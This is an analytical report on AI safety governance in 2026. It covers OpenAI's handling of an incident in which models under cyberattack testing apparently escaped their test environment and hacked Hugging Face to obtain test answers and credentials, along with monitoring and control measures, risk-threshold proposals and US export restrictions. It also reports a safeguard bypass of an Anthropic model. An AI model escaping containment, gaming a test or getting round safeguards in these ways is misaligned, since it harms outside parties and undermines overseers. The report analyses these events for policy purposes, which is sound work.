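OpenAI writes its own safety framework and judges whether its models have reached the thresholds in it. In the summer of 2026, it had to respond to a serious incident and, less than three weeks later, to a capability threshold. The two cases involved different models, so they allow a rough comparison of how one company acts on each kind of trigger.

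### From the first warning to the release plan

In July, while OpenAI was testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks, the models got out of the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for the answers to the test and obtained login credentials and some private data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's most capable product at the time, also took part.

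An internal OpenAI team had noticed much earlier, in late May, that AI agents had reached the internet without permission. On 5 July, the security team investigated an outage, closed the gaps it found and let the tests resume, but the people leading that response did not know how significant the earlier activity was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

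Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company began stopping the tests. It traced the break-in to its models on 20 July and announced this on 21 July. Also on 20 July, OpenAI described pausing an unreleased model that had escaped a test environment and posted on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

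On the night of 6 August, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), adding that Astra had played no part in the July break-in. A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than "High", the level below.

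Further tests supported the finding. Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark, but OpenAI worried that Astra's training data had included some of the answers, so it built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on this test. It also breached a hardened browser and a hardened operating system in trials led by experts. On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical and said its safeguards were now good enough for release.

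### What each trigger changed

| | July incident | Astra threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | About seven weeks from the first sign to the alarm, then action the same day | Announcement and first measures within a day of the conclusion |
| Security | Shutdown and encryption of the research model; stronger isolation of research work | Strictest controls for all work with Astra, including protection of its weights |
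| Monitoring | All training by trial and error, and all tests, in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools | Every use of Astra with tools |
| Pauses | Research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | Astra work that did not meet the new controls |
| Release terms | No direct change, since the main model was never for release | Advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers first |

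The new monitoring also shifted the burden of proof during an alarm. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that automated detectors check a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. For the most serious alarms, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Uncertainty is therefore reason to intervene, as it was under the "cannot rule out" standard that Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors, a substantial amount for a system that will usually find nothing.

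The pauses were partial. After the incident, OpenAI quickly restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then decided case by case which other work could resume. On 18 August, eleven days after the Astra announcement, it still had a significant number of Astra training runs and tests on hold. It moved safety work to the new, more secure systems first.

For the release, OpenAI planned to give a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions and later extend that access to more users who defend computer systems. It also trained Astra to refuse more requests. In tests that used tricks to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, leaving 8.5% for other safeguards to catch. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% in the same tests.

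OpenAI had a commercial reason to judge those safeguards adequate. Fortune (2026) reported on the day of the September announcement that the company regards sales of AI for cyberdefense as a critical source of revenue. That motive doesn't show that the judgment was wrong, but nobody outside the company had the power to overrule it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out who makes decisions about safety. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, recommends safeguards. Senior management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. OpenAI announced the Astra decisions without naming the people who made them. After the incident, the company began stopping the tests when its security alarm went off, and OpenAI (2026) reported that it was regularly briefing the board committee on the new controls. It also planned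 to take the completed review to the committee and the advisory group.

It is unclear how well staffed this process was. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Effects that cannot be separated

OpenAI paused some training of its newest models, including Astra, for two weeks, but its accounts of why differ. On 18 August, it presented the pause as part of its response to both the incident and the Astra findings. On 1 September, it linked the pause to the incident alone. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, and both the incident and the Astra findings contributed to that delay.

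The threshold response also depended on work that OpenAI had started because of the incident. The company had been strengthening its research systems for more than two weeks when it applied the strictest version of the new controls to Astra. Without the break-in, it might have reached the same conclusion on 6 August but with fewer safeguards ready.

By late July, AI safety experts were pointing out that the incident suggested OpenAI's models had already reached the Critical level, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. The models had found unknown flaws and broken into another company's systems without anyone directing them. It is debatable whether Hugging Face was a "hardened target", and OpenAI has not placed the research model at the Critical level. But the break-in may have made its staff more willing to say that they could not rule out that level for Astra.

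### Harm caused by the test itself

A developer that tests a model's ability to attack computer systems has to let it attack something, so the test itself can cause harm. In July, one such test harmed a company that had not agreed to take part.

The framework made such tests riskier by requiring OpenAI to test a version of the model that almost never refuses a request on safety grounds. The requirement exists because an attacker might get around the refusals, and it is a sensible way to measure the worst case. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to attack surrounding systems fell more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. But testing under those conditions would have revealed less about what a skilled attacker could achieve.

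Monitoring does not involve the same trade-off, because only observing the models would not have weakened the test. OpenAI monitored many training runs and most internal use of its coding agents, but not these tests. The company estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. That estimate benefits from hindsight, since OpenAI improved the system's detection of this kind of behavior while investigating the incident.

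Capability thresholds are also circular, because a developer needs test results to know which safeguards a model requires, but the tests may already need those safeguards. One solution is to secure the tests according to the capabilities the developer expects the model to have. OpenAI's framework includes a forecast-based trigger, since it calls for extra safeguards during the development of models that OpenAI forecasts will become Critical. The forecast has to come before the most dangerous tests, and it should assume that the new model will be more capable than the last.

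Securing the test does not remove every hazard. During the August tests, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws in real software, which OpenAI had to report to the software's maintainers.

### What the thresholds missed and what they caught

OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High for cybersecurity, so its threshold system had correctly classified the model as dangerous before July. The framework requires High models to have safeguards against misuse before release, and safeguards against their own unwanted actions before large-scale use inside the company. A test does not clearly count as either release or large-scale internal use. The framework also concentrates on "severe harm", defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The break-in was far less serious, but it showed that the people testing the most dangerous abilities were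 not watching the models closely enough, which could matter in a worse case.

This is a problem for laws that attach safeguards only to a model's release. The UK government's AI Security Institute also warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development. In September, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules based on capability (Lehane, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, 2026). To prevent another incident like July's, such rules would also have to cover testing and internal research.

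Outsiders have examined only part of what went wrong. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, to investigate, but limited them to the events of 7–13 July, according to Fortune (2026). That period leaves out the warnings in May and the alarm on 19 July. The public therefore depends mostly on OpenAI's own account of why nobody acted sooner, which is the most important question for an incident-based trigger.

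The Astra threshold prompted OpenAI to act before release. A trigger that applied only to models that had already caused an incident would not have covered Astra, which had not harmed anyone. OpenAI tightened security on 7 August, before it had finished the confirming tests. The slowdown may be the first public case of a leading AI company slowing a model specifically because of its cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

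The incident also improved the threshold assessment. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the July test and added decoy systems that a model could attack instead of solving its task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence about other kinds of failure, because OpenAI had just intensified its training against the behavior seen in July.

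### What the framework required at the Critical level

For a Critical model, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI stopped only the Astra work that fell short of its new controls. If those controls were the missing standard, OpenAI complied, but in that case it set the standard and began applying it on the same day, with no published text to compare it against.

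In its 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level. On 18 August it announced a revision, and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) linked this to Astra's approach to the threshold. Two weeks later OpenAI declared Astra both Critical and safe enough to release under the existing version. The threshold served as a warning, but the framework had not settled in advance what the company had to do once a model reached it.

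### The clause about rivals

The framework also allows OpenAI to lower its requirements in response to a competitor's actions. This wording dates from version 2 (15 April 2025). OpenAI's Astra announcement of 1 September 2026 still linked to the page that introduced that version, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

The clause applies if another developer develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. A release is therefore not necessary. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires for that kind of ability, on three conditions:

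- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- it publicly acknowledges the change
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this claim

OpenAI did not cite the clause in its Astra announcements. The clause may become relevant soon, because in August the company predicted that many other models, including ones that anyone can download, would reach similar abilities.

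The argument for the clause is that safeguards achieve less once a similar model is available without them. If attackers can already download an unguarded model, blocking them from Astra mostly inconveniences legitimate users. The clause is also stricter than Anthropic's 2026 policy in one respect. If OpenAI is unsure what a competitor has done, its full requirements stay in place, whereas Anthropic promises to delay only when it has strong enough evidence about its competitors.

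The conditions are still weaker than they look. If a rival's model refused only 20% of dangerous requests, OpenAI could cut its own refusal rate from 91.5% to 40% and remain more protective than the rival. The requirement not to add meaningfully to the overall risk should prevent this, but the more dangerous the rival's model is, the smaller OpenAI's addition will seem. If several companies adopted similar clauses, the least careful one would influence the safeguards of all the others. OpenAI would also decide for itself whether it had met the conditions.

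Even without this clause, rivals' behavior can affect decisions. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group is supposed to consider the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. That provision does not require OpenAI to disclose how much weight it gave to rivals.

### Would the July event count under the laws?

Under California's SB 53, the break-in probably falls outside three of the four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or injury, which nobody has reported, and a third requires catastrophic harm. The fourth covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but it excludes tests designed to provoke that behavior. The exclusion may not apply here, because OpenAI designed its test to provoke attacks on software it had supplied, not on its own controls, and some of the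 earlier conduct took place in training. A regulator would still have to decide whether the models deceived OpenAI or only got past its defenses.

The EU definition could apply if the data theft or the damage to Hugging Face's systems amounted to a breach of fundamental-rights law or serious harm to property. Neither is clear from the reported facts. It also matters which models count. In "some cases", OpenAI's framework for complying with both laws covers models it uses only internally, for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. The July event seems to be such a case.

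The proposed AI Kill Switch Act fits the behavior best because it defines loss of control so broadly, but it excludes structured testing. OpenAI could argue that the whole event was part of a test. The better reading is that the exclusion ends when a model leaves the test environment and attacks someone else, because tests are excluded on the assumption that their effects are contained. The bill's sponsors could make this clear by adding that limit to the text.

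Another, possibly more important, gap is that the bill covers only systems that earn a company at least $500 million a year. The research model responsible for most of the activity earned nothing, so if officials apply the revenue test to each model separately, the bill would cover GPT-5.6 Sol but not the research model.

OpenAI announced its role two days after its alarm went off, well within the 15 days that all these rules allow. But if the 15 days had started when staff noticed the unauthorized internet access in late May, they would have ended in mid-June, about a month before the break-in. None of the rules clearly requires a report of such an early sign. A duty to report near misses might have alerted people who could have stopped the tests, if the team that saw the unauthorized access had understood what it was.

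### Safety cases before training

On 28 September, OpenAI published guidelines that do not depend on an incident or a threshold. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes preparing structured safety documents before the company continues any major run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. Ideally, these would be safety cases, which are detailed, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration because new abilities make AI models harder to analyze.

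*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 on a Chinese news site, says the guidelines also require someone from another team to write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the safety case, which the training team must answer. The chief scientist and senior leaders from research and safety then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody responds in time to a high-priority alarm, and the company must publish its findings after a serious incident.

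The individual veto improves on the 2025 framework, under which management could reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice. The automatic pause addresses part of what went wrong before July, because it does not rely on staff to escalate an alarm. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and the company introduced the guidelines as internal practice that it expected to change. Like a bank's provisions under CECL, a safety case is due before anything has gone wrong, but the guidelines do not set a numerical limit on a training run's risk.

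## Proposals to set AI limits by estimated risk

Aviation and nuclear power, where safety cases are common, also have numerical limits on risk. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. The British nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in ten thousand a year per plant, and broadly acceptable below one in a million. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) asked whether AI developers could use similar limits. At the time, no leading developer appeared to have a clear limit on the likelihood and severity of the harm it would accept.

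### From a tolerable risk to a capability threshold

The method starts with a tolerable risk, such as a maximum yearly chance that AI-assisted attacks kill 1,000 people. Analysts then build a risk model, which maps the paths from an AI system's abilities to harm. For a biological attack, the path might run from the idea through development to release. The analysts look for the level of ability at which the estimated risk would pass the limit, and that level becomes the capability threshold. They also look for safeguards that would bring the risk back below the limit. The developer tests for the threshold as usual.

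Other industries offer little guidance on where to set the limit. Regulators accept annual probabilities ranging from one in a million to one in a hundred billion for accidents that kill 1,000 people. The right number also depends on which harms the limit covers and over what period. American regulators once applied a separate limit of 30 in a million to each of the three main dangers of a rocket launch, then replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. An AI limit that counted only harm within a year of release might miss a biological weapon that took several years to develop.

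Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in limits based on estimated risk. Such limits are defined by harm itself, and they let a developer compare cyber and biological dangers in the same unit. A company that commits to a number in advance also cannot decide afterwards that whatever risk it has found is acceptable.

A developer can still adjust the estimate to get a convenient answer, because there are few past incidents to learn from and analysts have to rely on models and expert judgment. The relevant knowledge is also divided, since developers know what their models can do while governments know more about potential attackers. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that estimates inform decisions without determining them. Developers would use estimates to help set capability thresholds, but would decide what to release mainly by testing what their models can do. If an estimate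 exceeded the limit, the developer might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests.

This protects against a bad estimate, but it also lets a developer dismiss an unwelcome one. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors about different steps of an attack, which would make it harder for any one of them to steer the overall estimate. They also point out that developers accept some level of risk whenever they release a model, whether or not they write it down.

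### A 25-fold range from two uncertain inputs

Suppose a regulator sets a limit of $1 billion a year on the damage that a model adds to cybercrime. Analysts estimate this damage by multiplying four numbers:

added damage = capable attackers × attempts per attacker per year × added chance of success × damage per success

They are fairly confident that each attacker makes five attempts a year and that a successful attempt costs $500 million. They are less sure of the number of attackers (100 to 500) and the added chance of success (0.05 to 0.25 percentage points).

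| Added chance of success | 100 attackers | 500 attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 percentage points | $125 million | $625 million |
| 0.25 percentage points | $625 million | $3,125 million |

Each of the two uncertain inputs varies by a factor of five, so the highest estimate is 25 times the lowest. Three of the four estimates are below the limit, and a developer that wanted to release the model could defend any of those three.

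The same uncertainty affects a capability threshold that analysts derive from the limit. The model could raise an attacker's chance of success by up to 0.4 percentage points before the damage reached $1 billion if there were 100 attackers, but by only 0.08 points if there were 500.

The calculation still gives the developer a target for safeguards, which would have to prevent about two-thirds of the added damage in the worst case. It also shows that better information about attackers would narrow the range as much as better tests of the model would.

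A limit on average damage has another weakness, because it treats a certain loss of $500 million the same as a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $500 billion. Regulators in other industries usually set several limits, allowing a lower probability for larger disasters.

### Expert estimates of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) modeled cyberattacks in much more detail. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), Barrett's team divided each type of attack into steps, using a public catalogue of hackers' methods. It then estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success at each step, and the damage.

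The team used two benchmarks of hacking ability to measure what an AI model could do. Experts judged what a given score would mean for each estimate, which the team turned into probability distributions. The team then repeatedly sampled from these distributions to produce a range for yearly damage.

Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026). The team also used AI models as simulated experts. In the ransomware scenario, the attacker has a 60% chance of getting in, and then a 50% chance of running malicious code. The five later steps have success rates of 70%, 65%, 90%, 85% and 80%. Multiplying all seven gives an 8.4% chance that the attack succeeds.

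Small improvements at several steps can therefore add up. If AI raised the first two chances to 75% and 65%, the attack would succeed 13.6% of the time. Barrett's team found that AI helped most with these two steps.

The study found that AI increased the risk for every type of attack. In some scenarios it gave attackers new abilities, and in others it let them attack more often or with less skill. This distinction may be more useful than any estimate of total risk, because it affects the choice of safeguard. A cap on requests per user would slow down mass attacks but do little to stop an attacker who needs the model's help only once.

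### A common minimum for all developers

Anterola and colleagues want every leading developer to use the same minimum thresholds and measure them the same way, though any company could be stricter. They give an example from April 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and Anthropic published test results for Claude Mythos Preview. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High under its framework and added safeguards. Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, so it required no added safeguards for Mythos Preview, the more capable model.

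| Risk | Unit | Proposed minimum threshold | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Dollars of added damage a year | Completing the simulated attack at least some of the time | Test results, plus assumptions about damage |
| Biological weapons | Casualties | None yet | Small trials and expert judgment |
| Automated AI research | Rate of progress on a benchmark index | Five times the past trend for at least three months | Benchmark scores |

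The cyber estimate starts from global cybercrime damage of about $500 billion a year without AI, a figure that could be as low as $100 billion or as high as $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues divide this total among ten types of attack and estimate how much a model like Mythos Preview would add to each. Under their assumptions, the damage depends heavily on who can use the model:

- if anyone can download it, $135.8 billion a year
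- if anyone can use it through the developer's servers, $67.9 billion
- if the developer also filters dangerous requests, $39.3 billion
- if only vetted users have access, $0.32 billion
- if only the developer uses it, less than $0.01 billion

They compare these figures with $1 billion, the amount of property damage that counts as catastrophic under California's SB 53. The comparison is rough because SB 53 refers to a single incident, while the estimates cover a whole year. To bring the estimated damage below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what it would be if access through the developer's servers were open.

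Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that most of the inputs are their own assumptions, including the effect of each kind of access, and they call the numbers illustrative. They also note that two methods give different estimates of how often an AI-assisted attack on a large company's network succeeds. The simulated attack suggests 60%, while Barrett's step-by-step figures suggest 8.4%.

A more basic problem is that about $50 billion of the $67.9 billion, mostly from phishing and other common crimes, would remain even for a model that never completed the simulated attack. A $1 billion limit would therefore have applied to much weaker models too. The estimate also leaves out any benefit to defenders, who can use AI to find and fix flaws. If AI defenses canceled out all the added damage from the common crimes, about $18 billion would remain, still far above the limit.

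The proposed cyber threshold is based on capability and does not depend on the dollar estimate. It applies when a model completes the simulated attack at a rate "distinguishable from zero" within a fixed computing budget. To prevent a single lucky run from deciding the result, the rule requires the lower end of a statistical confidence interval to be above zero. But with the interval used in the paper, one success is enough to meet that requirement. Requiring two or three successes would fix the problem. Leading models had crossed this threshold three months before the paper appeared, so the more useful question is where to set the next one. The paper proposes higher levels for finding new flaws and for breaking into well-defended targets.

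### Why biological risk has no number yet

Anterola and colleagues describe six stages of a biological weapons attack, from planning to avoiding detection. An attacker has to get through all of them, so the hardest stages limit the overall chance of success. If a stage that requires laboratory skill has a 1% chance of success, perfect advice on planning cannot raise the overall chance above 1%.

However, some stages offer more than one route. An attacker with three independent routes, each with a 10% chance of success, has a 27.1% chance that at least one works (1 − 0.9³). A model that includes only one route will understate the risk. AI tools for biological design and laboratory automation may also be making the hardest stages easier.

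The available trials do not settle how much AI helps people plan attacks. A 2024 study by the research organization RAND found no significant difference between attack plans that teams made with AI and plans made with the internet alone. In Anthropic's later trials, people with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it, and people with Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high. The next model, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful. These trials were small, and a model may give less help if it detects that it is being tested.

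Anterola and colleagues would set the threshold at a specified increase in the chance of a successful attack, for example a doubling, concentrated in the hardest stages of the attack. Nobody has yet produced the expert estimates this would require. Sophisticated modern attacks are so rare that experts would have to judge how a hypothetical attacker would fare, with no record to check their judgments against.

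### A speed limit for automated research

Anterola and colleagues base the threshold for automated AI research on the pace of AI progress rather than expected harm, because they think nobody can yet model how faster research would lead to harm. They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A developer would meet the threshold if its models improved five times as fast as the past trend for at least three months.

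They chose these numbers to match the companies' own thresholds. Three months at five times the trend produces fifteen months' worth of progress, twelve more than usual. Anthropic's threshold, a year at twice the trend, also produces twelve extra months. By this measure, Anthropic's models improved at about 2.7 times the past trend between Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Mythos Preview in April 2026, so they did not meet the proposed threshold.

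The two thresholds match only over those periods. A developer could progress at four times the trend for years without meeting the common threshold, while gaining three extra years of progress each year. Since Anthropic has already met its own threshold, a common minimum of five times the trend would add little to it.

The common threshold relies on the scores of finished models, so a developer would meet it only after finishing a model, whereas a forecast can also meet Anthropic's threshold.

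### What nobody can yet measure

Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop with 22 experts to list the unsolved problems. The hardest is checking an estimate. An insurer can compare its flood model with flood records, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened, and waiting for them would defeat the purpose of the models.

Researchers can still check parts of a risk model. For example, they can give novice hackers access to an AI system, measure how much it helps them, and compare the result with the model's estimate of that help. They can also vary each input to see which ones most affect the estimated risk. These checks can reveal errors, but even a model that passes them may leave out the way a real catastrophe would unfold.

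Another problem is that most models treat the steps of an attack as independent, yet an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at avoiding detection. If two steps each have a 10% chance of success, the chance of both succeeding is 1% if they are independent, but 10% if success at one always means success at the other. A model with ten inputs has 45 pairs of inputs that could be dependent, and estimating all of these dependencies may add more uncertainty than it removes.

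Risk models also cover only the scenarios that someone thought to include, so many of their totals are better read as minimums. A fixed model goes out of date as attackers and defenders change their methods. The workshop participants thought developers should update their risk models when the evidence changes, for example after a new kind of attack, and not only on fixed dates.

Few experts understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons. Using AI models in their place is cheaper, but it creates a conflict of interest if the model resembles the system whose risk it is estimating. The workshop paper cites studies in which AI estimates were plausible and consistent, but notes that nobody has shown them to be accurate for these risks.

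People also disagree about what to compare a new model with. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that developers use different baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and competitors' models. If five successive models each add 10% to the risk of the previous one, total risk rises by 61%, even though each release looks like a small step. Comparing each model with a limit on total risk would reveal this increase. Ziosi and colleagues also warn that capability thresholds often ignore the likelihood of harm, so replacing risk estimates with capability tests does not avoid the problem.

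People who favor estimates reply that a risk model can improve a decision without predicting the future precisely. Building one forces analysts to state their assumptions and shows which data are missing. Several imperfect models may also identify the same safeguard as the most helpful, even if their estimates of total damage differ widely. Jackson and colleagues compare this to climate science and epidemiology, where researchers combine the results of different models.

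This is a good argument for using risk models to choose safeguards, but a weaker one for setting a numerical limit, because a limit requires the estimated total to be about right. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that setting limits may call for cautious, upper-end estimates, whereas many current models produce lower-end ones. If a developer's estimate from such a model fell below the limit, that would show only that the dangers included in the model were small enough.

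### Limits based on perplexity

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a measure that avoids most of this guesswork. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads text in short pieces called tokens and gives a probability to each possible next one. Its perplexity is lower when it gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next.

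Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity. With natural logarithms, a value of 0.70 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 49.7%, and 0.68 means about 50.7%. Pachocki expects transformative new abilities to appear somewhere in this narrow range but does not know what they will be, and warns that developers may not be testing for them.

Pachocki therefore proposes shared limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross the first limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a replacement for current methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Later limits would follow the same pattern.

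This approach is appealing because perplexity improves fairly predictably as developers train better models, whereas a test of hacking ability can't reveal a danger nobody has thought of. Developers can also measure perplexity during training, before they run tests that might cause harm, as OpenAI's did in July. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks perplexity is a good candidate for one measure among several. He quotes a METR employee who thinks it is better than a limit on computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

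Log-perplexity is hard to compare between companies because they divide text into tokens differently. If two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total prediction error of 175, the one that divides it into 250 tokens has a log-perplexity of 0.70, while the one that divides it into 320 has a log-perplexity of about 0.55. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would make its models look closer to the limit. Measuring the error per character would solve this if all the companies used the same text.

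Another common objection is that a limit on perplexity would miss improvements made later in a model's development. Perplexity describes the base model, which has learned to predict text but has not yet had the training that makes it good at reasoning and long tasks. A company at the limit could keep its base model and put more effort into that later training. It could also train the base model on less of the kind of text used to measure perplexity, which would make the model look worse at prediction without making it much less capable elsewhere.

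In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress a limit on perplexity would miss. Among downloadable reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index still rose 52% as fast as those of the best downloadable reasoning models overall, with a margin of error from 35% to 75%. If this also held for the leading companies' models, such a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, particularly if a limit led companies to concentrate on other methods, which might make progress under the limit faster than in the past.

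Even a perfect measure of perplexity would not estimate expected harm. A model has the same perplexity whether the developer keeps it in a secure laboratory or lets anyone download it, but in the cyber estimate by Anterola and colleagues, releasing it raises the added damage from almost nothing to more than $135 billion a year. Perplexity also does not measure how many people want to misuse the model, how well their targets can defend themselves, or how much damage an attack would cause. The proposed limit would therefore be an indirect capability threshold, since perplexity only indicates what a model may be able to do.

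## Government restrictions on AI models before harm occurs

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models before anyone had publicly reported harm from either. It used export controls, which normally stop companies from selling sensitive goods, such as advanced chips, to certain foreign buyers. The department had not published any limit beforehand, whereas a limit on perplexity would bind developers that had already agreed to it.

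### Withdrawn after three days

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. It released Fable 5 to the general public with classifiers that block many cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic released it only to a small number of organizations that use it to defend computer systems.

On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a copy of the letter seen by Bloomberg (News Times, 2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in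 real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

### The reason and the evidence

Lutnick said he was concerned that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary or which military uses the models made possible.

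The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same day as the order, that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a bypass.

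Anthropic later tested other models on the same flaws. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also found the flaws, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration code. This suggests that the Amazon technique gave attackers little they did not already have. The tests are weaker evidence about what a better technique might extract from Fable 5, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result.

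Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he attributed the order to "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When asked whether his bureau had done this analysis, Kessler said that another part of the department was responsible for it and pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

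The department has not published that evaluation, any estimate of the probability or severity of harm, or the standard it used to decide when to lift the order. Without these, it is impossible to tell whether officials used a risk model or were just alarmed by the Amazon report. They issued the order in response to a warning, but no known trigger required them to do so.

### A new use of export law

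Lutnick cited two legal powers. One lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets the department tell a company that it needs a license because a product might reach a foreign military intelligence service. According to Just Security, the department has regularly sent such "is-informed" letters to companies that export chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

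Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, identifies several problems with applying these powers to Anthropic:

- The department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology.
- In 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had advised companies that using software remotely does not count as an export.
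- The military intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but the order covered foreigners from every country.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Fable 5's users see its answers but not its weights. The government could reply that a foreign company can train its own model on enough of those answers. This argument is unlikely to succeed, according to the essay, because export rules don't treat ordinary software as source code even if a skilled engineer could reconstruct the code from it.

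Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the Commerce Department's authority. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the usual court review of federal agencies, so challengers mostly have to argue that the government exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. The department lifted the order a week after the suit.

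### What the withdrawal cost

Customers lost access to both models without warning. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies that had built Fable 5 into their own software to find every tool that used it, including those that passed requests along automatically.

The order also took the models away from people who protect computer systems. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reports that more than a hundred technology and security executives asked the government to reverse it. They wrote that it had "taken the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it. They could not have known what classified evidence the government held, but the loss they described was real, and a rule that counts only the harm a model might do will not account for it.

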